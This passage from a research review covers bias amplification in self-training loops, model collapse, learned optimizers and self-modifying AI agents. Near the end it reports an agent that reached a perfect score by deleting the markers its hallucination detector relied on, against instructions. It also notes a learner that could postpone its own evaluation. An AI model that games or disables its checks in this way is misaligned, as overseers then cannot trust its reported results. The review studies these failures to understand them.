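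Cui and Yu propose varying the starting point to distinguish samplers from models that repeat proportions. Samplers should end at the same distribution from any start, but if a model repeats proportions on coin flips, its chance of ending at all heads equals the initial share of heads. They tested six models, though not the original GPT-4. On coin flips, GPT-4o-mini closely matched the prediction for a model that repeats proportions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, the only other result where it could have got stuck. On life expectancy, all six settled on similar answers wherever they started. A model can therefore drift to its prior on one question and depend on accidents on another, and the final distribution from a single start doesn't show which happened.

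### How self-training amplifies a bias

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that language models in a loop behave like pickers, and that the hypothesis their prior favours will come to dominate. They claim this is guaranteed, which is too strong, because pickers in the two-symbol example keep switching when the symbols are informative enough. But their experiments show that amplification is common.

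In the first, a model saw examples of which objects turned on a light. It stated a rule that labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", then used the rule to generate examples for the next round. To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn the screen off after the experiment, using six prompts of varying strength. When the examples gave little evidence, five of the six prompts made the model nearly certain that the screen was "off", although the original rule labelled it "undetermined".

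In the second, a model repeatedly invented acronyms after seeing the ones from the previous round. The share of initial acronyms that were common words varied from 10% to 50%. By the final round, the share was above 90% for every starting level except the lowest, where it averaged 44%.

Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B over several rounds on its own answers, using another language model as a judge to choose the most helpful ones. The answers became more helpful and steadily longer. Because the researchers knew to look for this bias, they could slow the lengthening by telling the judge to prefer concise answers, but helpfulness suffered when the instruction was too strong.

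### Ten generations of self-training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, measured how language changes when models train on model-written text. They used two 2023 models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

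Without any filter, LLaMA-2's English became more regular. The share of regular verb forms in a test set rose from 62% to 87%, with similar rises in German and Turkish. The model lost rare constructions first. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

Guo and colleagues' main claim is that similar meanings get similar sentence structures more consistently at first, then less consistently in later generations. Their measure of this consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They attribute the early rise to a bias towards simple structure and the later fall to the lack of any pressure to communicate. To check that the rise was not just the removal of noise from the original text, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already regular. The measure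 rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and ended at 0.33.

Five runs are enough to establish the largest of these changes, the rise in regular verbs, which appears in both models. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that with five runs, their nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contain the true value only 81–83% of the time, so a rise from 0.52 to 0.54 is too small to support the conclusion they draw from it. They also found that the exponent describing how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones dropped from 1.07 to 0.82. They read this as a loss of rare words, but a lower exponent normally means a flatter distribution, in which rare words have a larger share.

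The two kinds of starting text led to similar final values, 0.31 and 0.33, as expected if the base model's biases determined the result. The design also makes this outcome more likely, because every generation starts from the same base model, just as every learner in Griffiths and Kalish's proof starts from the same prior. Running more seeds would not show what happens when a model carries its changed weights forward.

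### Noise, temperature and accumulating data

Sampling noise alone would be far too slow to change common patterns this much. With 50,000 samples per round, a coin model would take about 35,000 rounds to lose half its variety. Rare constructions are more vulnerable to noise, but for common ones to change this much, something has to push them in the same direction every round.

One such push comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which turns a 70–30 choice into 74–26. If each round replaced all the data, a 70% preference would pass 95% in the sixth round and 99.9% by the tenth. Temperature cannot fully explain the rise and fall in structure, because the same pattern appeared more slowly at a temperature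 of 1.

One outside data point per round does little to counter the effect of sampling at a low temperature. Suppose a tenth of each round's data come from the original 70–30 source and the rest come from the model at a temperature of 0.8. The model then settles at about 94% for the more common outcome. If half the data come from outside, it settles at about 75%. A larger sample reduces noise but does not weaken the effect of temperature, so the proportion of outside data matters rather than the number of outside points.

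A common reply to warnings about collapse is that developers add generated data to their old data instead of replacing it. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and others, which found that accumulating data protects against collapse. The coin model shows why. Suppose we start with 50 outside tosses, add 50 generated ones per round and keep them all. Later additions move the share of red less and less, as in the urn, so the model loses only about 1.3% of its expected variety, however many rounds follow. If we replaced the data each round, the model would eventually lose all its variety.

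Accumulating data is less effective at preventing the drift caused by sampling at a temperature other than 1. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that keeps all its training data and adds its own output. It proves that, unless enough outside data arrive in every round, any temperature below 1 eventually concentrates the output on a small set, and any temperature above 1 eventually makes it uniform over a large set. The original data stay in the training set, but their share of it shrinks towards zero.

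This can take a very long time. In the 70–30 example at a temperature of 0.8, doubling the total data raises 70% to about 73%. Reaching 95% takes more than 300 times the original amount of data, whereas it takes only six rounds if each round replaces the data.

Outside data also protect only what they contain. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model that chooses among a fixed set of categories. If every round of training includes real examples of some categories and only generated examples of the others, the model eventually stops producing the others. Scholten and colleagues use this effect to remove private information from language models. For a developer who wants to keep a behaviour, outside data about other behaviours are therefore not enough.

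### Filtering by an outside test

Developers can also discard bad output before training on it. When Guo and colleagues kept the 70% of passages that scored best on comprehension and summarising tasks, their measure of structure ended at 0.48, compared with 0.31 without the filter and 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. The filter did not stop all drift, since the share of regular English verbs still rose from 62% to 71%.

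Checking a model's rules with a separate program seems to work better than having the model check them itself. In Ren and colleagues' light experiment, the final rules from an older version of GPT-3.5 fitted an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. This rose to 7.0 when the model checked its own rules each round, and to 7.7 when a separate program checked them. The share of runs that reached the intended rule rose from 15% to 20% with self-checking and to 45% with the separate program. With Claude 3 Haiku, self-checking lowered that share from 30% to 15%, while the separate program raised it to 50%.

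A filter also changes what the loop converges on. Scholten and colleagues prove that if a model repeatedly trains on its own answers, selected by a scoring rule, its answers converge on the highest possible score, provided that it had some chance of producing such answers at the start. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are of the highest-scoring type, and each round it generates answers in pairs and trains on the better of each pair. The share of other answers is squared every round, so the highest-scoring type grows from 1% to over 99% in nine rounds. This is rapid improvement if the filter measures what its designers want, but answers that score well only because of a flaw in the filter can take over just as quickly.

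### Longer training sessions

Chazelle and Wang show that a chain can also preserve its first language for ever if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. In their scheme, learner t sees

(4/d²) × ln( n × t / (ε × p) )

sentences. Here n is the number of possible languages, p is the prior of the first language, ε is the acceptable chance of losing it, and d measures how different it is from its nearest rival, on a scale from 0 to 1.

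For hypothesis B in the two-symbol example, n is 2, p is 0.3 and d² is 0.36. If ε is 5%, the first learner needs 55 symbols, the thousandth 132 and the millionth 208. Every learner in an endless chain will then hold B with a probability of at least 95%, even though the prior favours A. With a fixed 55 symbols per round, the chain would eventually return to the prior, but its chance of leaving B in any round would be less than four in a million.

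The method requires little extra training only when the possible languages are clearly distinct. For a continuous range of languages, which Chazelle and Wang model with bell curves, their guarantee requires session length to grow roughly in proportion to t. If learners pick their teachers at random, session length need only grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of t. The method also preserves whatever the chain started with, whether or not it was right. In the coin model, longer sessions would reduce noise but leave the effect of temperature unchanged.

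### Which of these conditions training meets in 2026

None of these studies measured how much model-written text is used to train commercial models in 2026, so nobody can calculate the speed of drift from their formulas. Their assumptions can still be compared with common training methods.

A completely closed loop is unlikely in practice. Developers hold large stores of human text and can keep old data while adding new. Systems in use also keep receiving feedback from people and from tests such as running code. The total collapse that Jangjoo and colleagues describe would require developers to discard all of this.

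The conditions for a slower, selective drift are much easier to meet. Ren and colleagues list more than ten methods in which a language model learns from its own output, often after a judge has ranked or filtered it. Developers commonly generate text at temperatures other than 1. Some methods start each round from the same base model, so its biases act afresh every time, as in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Others carry the weights forward from round to round, so chance changes from early rounds can persist as well.

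Drift is therefore most likely in behaviour that the filter does not test and outside data rarely cover. Code that fails its tests gets corrected, but a habit such as writing longer answers can grow for many rounds, especially if the judge is another language model that also scores longer answers higher.

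## Whether a learned learning rule stays stable on new problems

The convergence results assume that future tasks come from the same source as past ones. In the real world, a self-revising learner will eventually encounter a task from a different source, and the four views differ on how well its learned bias will work there. Learned optimizers are a good test case because researchers can train one on small problems in a few hours and then try it on a model a million times larger.

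### How a learned optimizer works

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased. An optimizer turns these gradients into weight changes. The simplest optimizer multiplies each gradient by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the weight. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, also uses running averages of past gradients and their squares.

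A learned optimizer uses a small neural network in place of the hand-written formula. Much of the current work follows *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, start from an optimizer that has only 197 weights of its own. For each weight in the model it trains, it takes in the weight's value, its gradient and several running averages, and puts out a direction d and a magnitude m. It then subtracts

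0.001 × d × exp(0.001 × m)

from the weight. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train a model of any size.

An outer loop trains the optimizer. It starts a model with random weights, lets the optimizer train it for, say, 2,000 steps, and records the average loss. To improve the optimizer, the loop shifts the optimizer's weights slightly in opposite directions, runs the training with each version, and moves the weights towards the version with the lower average loss. Researchers often prefer this method, called an evolution strategy, to calculating gradients through the whole run, because those gradients can become enormous. In the general form of the loop, the optimizer's weights hold the bias p(t), and the outer loop is the rule of revision U.

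Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) demonstrate such a bias in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. They ran optimizers on the loss ½(x − y)², which is zero wherever x equals y. From (3, 1), Adam goes to the nearest solution, (2, 2). Their learned optimizer also heads for the line of solutions, but then moves along it to (0, 0), even though the loss is no lower there. It had learned to favour small weights from its earlier tasks, where the outer loop scored it on data that the models had not trained on. The choice of score matters, since *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) reports that an optimizer scored on training loss reduced that loss faster but did poorly on test data.

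In AI safety, "learned optimizer" can also mean a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, uses the term this way. The optimizers in this section only update weights. Metz and colleagues cite Hubinger's paper when they say that learned optimizers might become a source of "alignment drift", though they see no immediate danger from their own. They also admit that they have no good way to tell which biases an optimizer has learned.

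### A step size that worked before

A learned rule can fail on a new problem even if it was the best possible rule for the old ones. Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss is a bowl with curvature c, so that the gradient is c times the distance from the bottom. With a step size of s, each step gives

new error = (1 − s × c) × old error.

If all past tasks had curvatures between 3.3 and 10, the safest fixed step size is 0.15, which at least halves the error at every step. At a curvature of 10, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the optimum and lands half as far away on the other side. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the error by −1.25, so the error grows by a quarter each time and is 87 times its original size after 20 steps.

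The limit is a curvature of 13.3, where each step lands exactly as far from the minimum as it started. More tasks of the old kind would have made the learner more certain of the 0.15 step size but given it no information about this limit.

A learner can do better if it keeps revising its step size on the new problem. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, use gradient descent to adjust the step size as well. For a single weight, their rule is

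new s = old s + κ × (latest gradient) × (previous gradient),

where κ sets how fast the step size changes. When the weight overshoots, the two gradients have opposite signs and s falls. Suppose the learner starts one unit from the bottom of the bowl with curvature 15, and s is 0.15. If κ is 0.0001, the error is down to about 2% after five steps, and s settles near 0.08. If κ is 0.01, the first correction makes s negative, and after two steps the error is 51 times its original size.

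Chandra and colleagues also stacked several levels, each adjusting the one below. In one test, adding a single level raised a network's accuracy from 77% to 88%, as the step size increased from 0.01 to 0.145. As with priors over priors, extra levels reduced the dependence on the starting point without removing it. Taller stacks depended less on the values people chose at the start when those values were too small, but stacks of every height failed when the values were far too large.

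### Building stability in

Harrison and colleagues extend the one-weight analysis to many weights. Leaving out random noise in the data, each step multiplies the errors by a matrix,

A = I − (αI + P)H.

- H contains the curvatures of the loss.
- P is the learned part of the update.
- α is the size of an ordinary gradient step that the designers add by hand.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves errors unchanged.

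An eigenvalue of A is the factor by which A multiplies errors in one particular direction. Errors cannot keep growing if all the eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. Harrison and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that none goes beyond these limits if

−α ≤ smallest eigenvalue of P, and largest eigenvalue of P ≤ 2/(largest curvature) − α.

The first condition shows that the hand-designed step can correct a bad learned one. Suppose P has an eigenvalue of −0.03 in a direction with curvature 10. The learned part then moves uphill and, on its own, multiplies the error by 1.3 at each step. With α at 0.05, the factor falls to 0.8. However, the second condition means that this α also lowers the largest safe eigenvalue of P from 0.2 to 0.15.

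Instability also disrupts the optimizer's training. The loss after t steps depends on A multiplied by itself up to 2t times. If A has an eigenvalue of 1.25, the loss after 20 steps is about 7,500 times its starting value, so a few such runs can outweigh everything the outer loop would learn from the others. In a simulation, the optimizer came close to the best possible performance within 1,000 outer steps when α was well chosen. When α was poorly chosen, it needed up to 100 times as many steps or never reached that performance.

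The 197-weight optimizer already carried information forward only in running averages, which cannot grow without limit by themselves. Harrison and colleagues made three further changes and called the new version STAR. They added a step based on Adam and a similar hand-designed rule, whose size the network controls. They pulled the network's own weights towards zero during outer training, which keeps the learned part small. They also divided the network's output by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

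In the quadratic analysis, the last change is equivalent to dividing the step by the square root of the curvature. If a step multiplies the error by −0.5 at a curvature of 10, it then multiplies the error by −0.84 at a curvature of 15, instead of −1.25 without the change. The curvature above which the error grows rises from 13.3 to 17.8, so the stable range is wider but still limited.

The outer loop scored the optimizers on runs of 2,000 steps. The unmodified version diverged on longer runs, while STAR remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps. After training only on a task in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing, STAR could train a language model with 175 times as many parameters. The unmodified version diverged on that model and on the three other new tasks that Harrison and colleagues highlight.

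STAR was trained on only one task, so its stability on these tasks came from assumptions that people built in, not from wider experience. That stability still depended on how strongly they had pulled the optimizer's weights towards zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the loss of a real network doesn't have a simple bowl shape.

### Training on far more tasks

Google researchers also tried the opposite approach of giving an optimizer so much experience that few problems would be new to it. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip) to train an optimizer called VeLO on a huge variety of small models. On 83 similar test tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned step size, and about half of them more than four times faster.

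It performed worse outside that range. It did worse than hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. It had been trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a chemistry task, it was far better than the usual optimizer for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 steps its results became worse even in absolute terms. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand still.

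VeLO learned its update rule on models that all started from random weights, and when it took over a partly trained model, the loss jumped immediately. It also has to know the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes. A system that keeps learning after release never goes back to random weights and has no planned last step, so it would break both assumptions.

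### Learned optimizers in 2026

Later researchers made more progress by having the optimizer learn less. *Celo* (2025) presents a way to train a learned optimizer with much less compute, but adds that such optimizers are not yet ready for production use. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that Celo failed on large tasks because it learned both how to update the weights and how to change the step size over a run. Its successor, Celo2, learns only how to update the weights. It rescales every update to a standard size, and the user chooses the step size.

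Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, on four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. It remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its training, and on an image task that ran 25 times longer. For each task, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes and kept the best. In the bowl example, a user who tried several step sizes would soon find that 0.1 works at a curvature of 15. The learned update carried over to new problems, but a person still had to supply the step size, which is what fails to carry over in the bowl example.

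Moudgil and colleagues also improved the optimizer by randomly rescaling the models' weights during outer training, which exposed it to a wider range of gradients. Without the rescaling, the loss on a small language model was 4.42 instead of 3.81.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) address long runs in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. Outer training usually restarts each model from random weights, so an optimizer is trained much more on the start of a run than on the end. Their method saves a model at its lowest loss and often resumes from there. Using this method aggressively on its own made outer training unstable, because the optimizer was trained on hard cases before it could handle easy ones. They fixed this by first training the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually letting it deviate.

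Trained this way, Celo2's design outperformed AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. On image tasks, the learned optimizers also overfitted under settings that suited AdamW, and did best when the training images were more heavily altered. The choice of optimizer therefore affected which solution the model reached, as well as how quickly it trained.

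*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) restricts the learning rule even more tightly. Its optimizer can only mix averages of past gradients, in non-negative proportions, and choose how far to move. Training it took less than one GPU-hour, on models with at most 8,450 parameters. Across 12 new tasks, it did 5.3% better on average than Adam with standard settings, while VeLO did 4.5% better and Celo2 did 6% worse. Differences in tuning may explain some of Celo2's gap, since Moudgil and colleagues had picked the best step size for each task.

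Choi and colleagues also tried their optimizer on BERT-Base, a language model about 10,000 times larger than the models the optimizer was trained on. The loss was 7.41 with both their optimizer and Adam, compared with about 3.5 for their tiny version of BERT. Neither optimizer seems to have trained the large model well, so the tie is weak evidence that the learned optimizer stays stable at that size.

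As of 2026, an optimizer trained with little compute can work on problems very different from those it was trained on, provided that people fix the parts most likely to fail. This supports the view that a learner still depends on its starting point. VeLO had far more training than Celo2, yet Celo2 did better on the largest model that Moudgil and colleagues tried with both.

### Optimizers that train optimizers

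In all these cases, the outer loop used a fixed update rule. Between 2020 and 2022, Google researchers tried using learned optimizers in the outer loop as well.

In the 2020 experiment, Metz and colleagues used Adam to train an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks. They then used the trained optimizer to train new optimizers of the same design from random weights. It did this about as well as Adam for 10,000 outer steps, but then the new optimizers got worse and diverged. The longest runs in the first optimizer's own training were also 10,000 steps, so it may have failed because it was run for longer than it had been in training.

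When using Adam, the researchers had also limited every outer gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. They expected the learned optimizer to work without this limit, but it made no progress until they restored the limit.

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed the hand-designed optimizer. They had ten optimizers with random starting weights train one another. About every three hours, the system picked two at random, tested them on 100 tasks and kept the better one and the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, it then chose a different optimizer from the group as the trainer. Occasionally it also changed how many steps the optimizers ran before each update.

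At first, the optimizers either diverged or learned very slowly. After several days, some had become good enough to train the others faster, which produced better trainers. After ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam on the training tasks, even when Adam's step size was tuned for each task.

The regular comparisons, a simple acceptance test for self-modification, probably kept the population from failing, since they removed optimizers that had diverged. They relied on tasks from outside, so the loop was never fully closed. Metz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a population makes training more stable, but they report no run without the comparisons, so it's hard to say how much the comparisons contributed.

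In 2022, Metz and colleagues tried to use VeLO to train another optimizer of the same design. The loss fell at first, then diverged after about 500 outer steps, even though VeLO's training tasks had included some learned optimizers. VeLO trained the simpler 2020 design for three days with steady improvement. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", and that the 2020 and 2021 optimizers had not been reliable enough to do all the outer training. The 2026 work has focused on transfer to larger models instead, and Huang and colleagues went back to AdamW for the outer loop.

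### Comparing runs from different starts

The 2021 experiment gives the convergence view some support, because ten random and mostly useless starting points led to good optimizers. However, the optimizers could all perform well without having learned the same bias. Two of them could score equally well on every task and still stop at different points on the line where x equals y.

Even if the ten final optimizers shared a bias, they might have inherited it from one ancestor, so the experiment is closer to one run than to ten. Ten days allow about 80 comparisons. Suppose each comparison replaced the loser with a copy of the winner, as is usual in this kind of training. If one optimizer and its copies always won, they would take over the whole group after about 25 comparisons on average. Even if winners were chosen at random, all ten would descend from a single starting optimizer after an average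 of 81 comparisons.

Learned optimizers may also differ in lasting ways. In 2020, Metz and colleagues found that optimizers that performed equally well on the training tasks could respond differently to further training, and they did not know why. They had to keep several candidates because they couldn't tell in advance which would improve. Harrison and colleagues report that an optimizer's performance often depends heavily on the random seed.

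A direct test would run many groups from different random starts, with no copying between them, until their scores stopped improving, and then compare their biases as well as their scores. Researchers could start each optimizer at the same points around the line x = y and record where it stopped, then raise the curvature of a bowl until the optimizer diverged. Some groups should see the same tasks in a different order, and others should train without the selection step.

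If the learned bias converges, the differences between groups should shrink towards the level of measurement noise during training. If early accidents entrench it, the groups should keep different resting points and limits even after their scores have levelled off. If it drifts, repeated measurements of the same group should keep changing.

Compute is less of an obstacle than it was. The 2021 experiment used about 120 million core-hours, so thirty copies would need 3.6 billion. Huang and colleagues trained their optimizers in less than 7 GPU-hours each, so thirty of those would take about 200 GPU-hours. Self-training from random weights would be slower than training with AdamW, but a small version of the experiment is now realistic.

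## Whether testing each change keeps a self-modifying learner on course

The optimizers that trained one another in 2021 probably benefited from regular comparisons on outside tasks. A learner could test every change to itself in the same way, keeping those that improve results and undoing the rest. Harmful changes would then not last, whether they came from drift or an early accident. How well this works depends mostly on what the test measures.

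### Undoing changes that do not pay

An early method of this kind is the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) describe in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. The learner has a policy, a set of probabilities for choosing its next action, and some of its actions change the policy itself. Each such change is a shift of inductive bias. Before making one, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a list in which the newest entry is on top. The stack also holds checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward R up to then. At time t, an evaluation goes as follows:

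1. If the stack holds no checkpoint, record one with the current time and reward, and carry on.
2. Otherwise, take the newest checkpoint, made at time t′, and calculate the reward per unit of time since then, (R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′).
3. Calculate the same figure for the checkpoint below it, or for the learner's whole life if there is none.
4. If the figure from step 2 is higher, keep all remaining changes, record a new checkpoint and carry on.
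5. If it is not, undo every change made since t′, delete that checkpoint and return to step 1.

Suppose a learner makes change A at minute 100, when its total reward is 10, change B at minute 200, when the total is 25, and change C at minute 300, when it is 60. Just before B and again just before C, the learner evaluates its earlier changes and finds nothing to undo. At minute 400 the total is 75.

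| Counting from | Reward since then | Minutes | Reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 75 | 400 | 0.19 |
| Change A | 65 | 300 | 0.22 |
| Change B | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Change C | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |

The reward rate since C is lower than the rate since B, so the learner undoes C. The rate since B is higher than the rate since A, so it keeps both B and A. A gets credit for reward that arrived after B, because A may have made B possible.

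The learner runs only once, so it cannot compare its results with those it would have had without a change. Suppose tasks happened to get easier after minute 300, and total reward at minute 400 was 100 with C but would have been 105 without it. The learner would keep C, even though it was harmful, because the reward rate since C (0.40 per minute) would be higher than the rate since B (0.375). The learner can also undo a good change because of bad luck. If all reward stopped at minute 300 for some outside reason and the next evaluation came at minute 500, the learner would undo C and then B, although reward had come in faster after B than at any earlier time.

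Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a learner that searched for short programs to steer through a maze to up to seven goals. Whenever a program worked, a simple rule made its instructions more probable. The learner needed 1.82 million steps for the whole series of tasks with this rule alone, but 0.87 million when it could also undo changes. With undoing, it finished with 63 changes still in effect, compared with 996 without.

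In one case, the learner had become strongly biased towards the shortest program for the fifth goal, which made the program for the sixth hard to find. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid some of that bias. The first time the learner faced the set of six goals, it found them all in 85,000 steps, compared with 192,000 for a learner that could not undo changes.

The algorithm only partly solved the problem. Even with it, learners that kept what they had learned when a new set of goals arrived needed a total of 9,920 steps in their last rounds on the four sets, while those that started afresh with each set needed only 6,230. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute the difference to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions. A change that quickly leads to an acceptable solution can pass every evaluation and still make the best one harder to find.

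Deciding when to evaluate a change is also difficult, because reward can arrive long after the change that earned it and no waiting time suits every task. In a second version, the learner therefore chose the time itself. It made about 500,000 changes to its own policy, of which about 200 survived, and it learned a function that random search would have needed about 10^17 attempts to find. But one of its instructions postponed the next evaluation until a chosen number of rewards had arrived, so a policy could stay in place for a while by delaying its own evaluation.

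### Requiring a proof in advance

A learner could avoid bad luck and delayed tests by making only those changes that it can prove to be useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u, which gives a value to possible futures. The machine carries out a rewrite of its code only after proving that

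u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching).

The right-hand side covers every other rewrite the search might find later, so a proof shows both that the change is an improvement and that making it now is better than waiting for a better one. The proof also accounts for how the change will affect later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given u and consistent axioms.

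Axioms can be consistent and still be false. Suppose one of the machine's axioms is that a thermometer is always accurate. The machine could then validly prove that deleting its routine for cross-checking the thermometer would save time and do no harm. If the thermometer later failed, the machine would act on wrong temperatures without the routine that could have revealed the fault.

The utility function u is equally hard to correct. A Gödel machine can rewrite u only if the new function is better according to the old one, so a mistake in u tends to persist. The machine may also end its own learning in some environments. In Schmidhuber's example, reward is highest for repeating one action as fast as possible forever, so the machine may delete its proof searcher. A Gödel machine can revise everything, whereas a hierarchical Bayesian learner cannot revise its top level. But the machine's initial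 axioms and utility function determine what counts as an improvement, so it depends on its starting point just as much.

The machine must also reject any beneficial change that it cannot prove is beneficial, which in practice would be nearly all of them. For instance, a proof that a new tool helps a coding program would have to account for the language model that uses the tool and for the task.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

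Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore went back to testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model's weights never change. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The system picks agents with higher benchmark scores more often, but a low score does not keep an agent out of the archive. The agents cannot change the rules for picking.

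The system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes or when the system kept only the latest working agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that rejected every change that lowered the score would have ended the lineage that produced it.

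Selecting agents by score also exaggerates the gain. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and picking the top scorer favours lucky agents.

Later systems change both the test and what the agents may edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent and its descendants (its clade) perform. Like the success-story algorithm, this method gives a change credit for what follows from it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which agents can edit the procedure that modifies them. That procedure was one of the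 parts that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed.

### Models that change their own weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a method in which a language model reads a new passage, writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit, and then trains on that list. To teach the model to write useful self-edits, the researchers had it write five for each of 50 passages. They trained a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the model to imitate the best self-edit for each passage, and ran the procedure twice. SEAL thus changes both what the model knows and how it writes its own training material, which is part of its learning rule.

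The base model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5%, and adding self-edits from the untrained model gave 39.7%. After the two rounds, self-edits gave 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% from material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

The test covered only the passage that the model had just studied, so it did not penalise forgetting earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, although it did not collapse. They suggest adding a penalty for this forgetting. They also suggest that the model could write its own test questions when nobody has supplied any, but a bias that affected its lessons could then affect the test in the same way.

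Hope, the model in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), keeps changing without any outside check that accepts or rejects the result. *Nested Learning* treats a model and its training as nested learning problems, each with its own data, speed and training objective. Hope learns how to change its own update rule as it reads, and its memories change at different speeds, so slow ones can help restore what fast ones have lost. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on continual learning, including learning new languages and new classes of object. Their evaluations measure performance and memory, but not whether or where the update rule settles.

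*VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part of Hope to images, suggests that stability cannot be taken for granted. One set of memories stores content while others control the learning rate and how much the model retains, so the content and the learning rule change together. These updates were unstable without limits, so the designers had to add a scheme that controls the step size, just as people had to supply the part that kept the learned optimizers stable.

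### What a test leaves free to change

The central objection to all these tests is that they protect only what they measure. Suppose each revision randomly changes both a learner's score and some trait that the test does not measure, and the change in the trait has a standard deviation of one unit. The learner keeps a revision only if the score rises. If the two changes are independent, the trait's standard deviation after 100 accepted revisions is 10 units, the same as after 100 revisions without a test. The test slows this drift by rejecting half of all revisions, but does not stop it.

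Suppose changes in the trait have a correlation of only 0.1 with changes in the score. Each accepted revision then moves the trait an average of 0.08 units in the direction associated with higher scores. After 100 accepted revisions, this adds up to 8 units, slightly less than the 10 units of random variation. After 1,000, it adds up to 80 units, compared with about 32 from chance. The test has given the learner a new bias, possibly one that nobody intended. A filter on self-generated training data has the same effect.

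A learner can also satisfy the test without doing what the test was meant to check. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop its language model from sometimes writing out the results of a tool it had never run. To detect this fault, they used markers that the agent's code recorded whenever a real tool ran. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the detector had nothing to find. The test thus ranked a false solution above a real one, and a system that picks parents by score would go on to build on the false one.

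### Held-out tests and limits on change

One reply is to hide the test from the learner. In the markers case, the researchers had already hidden the detection code from the agents, which made this kind of cheating less frequent but did not prevent it.

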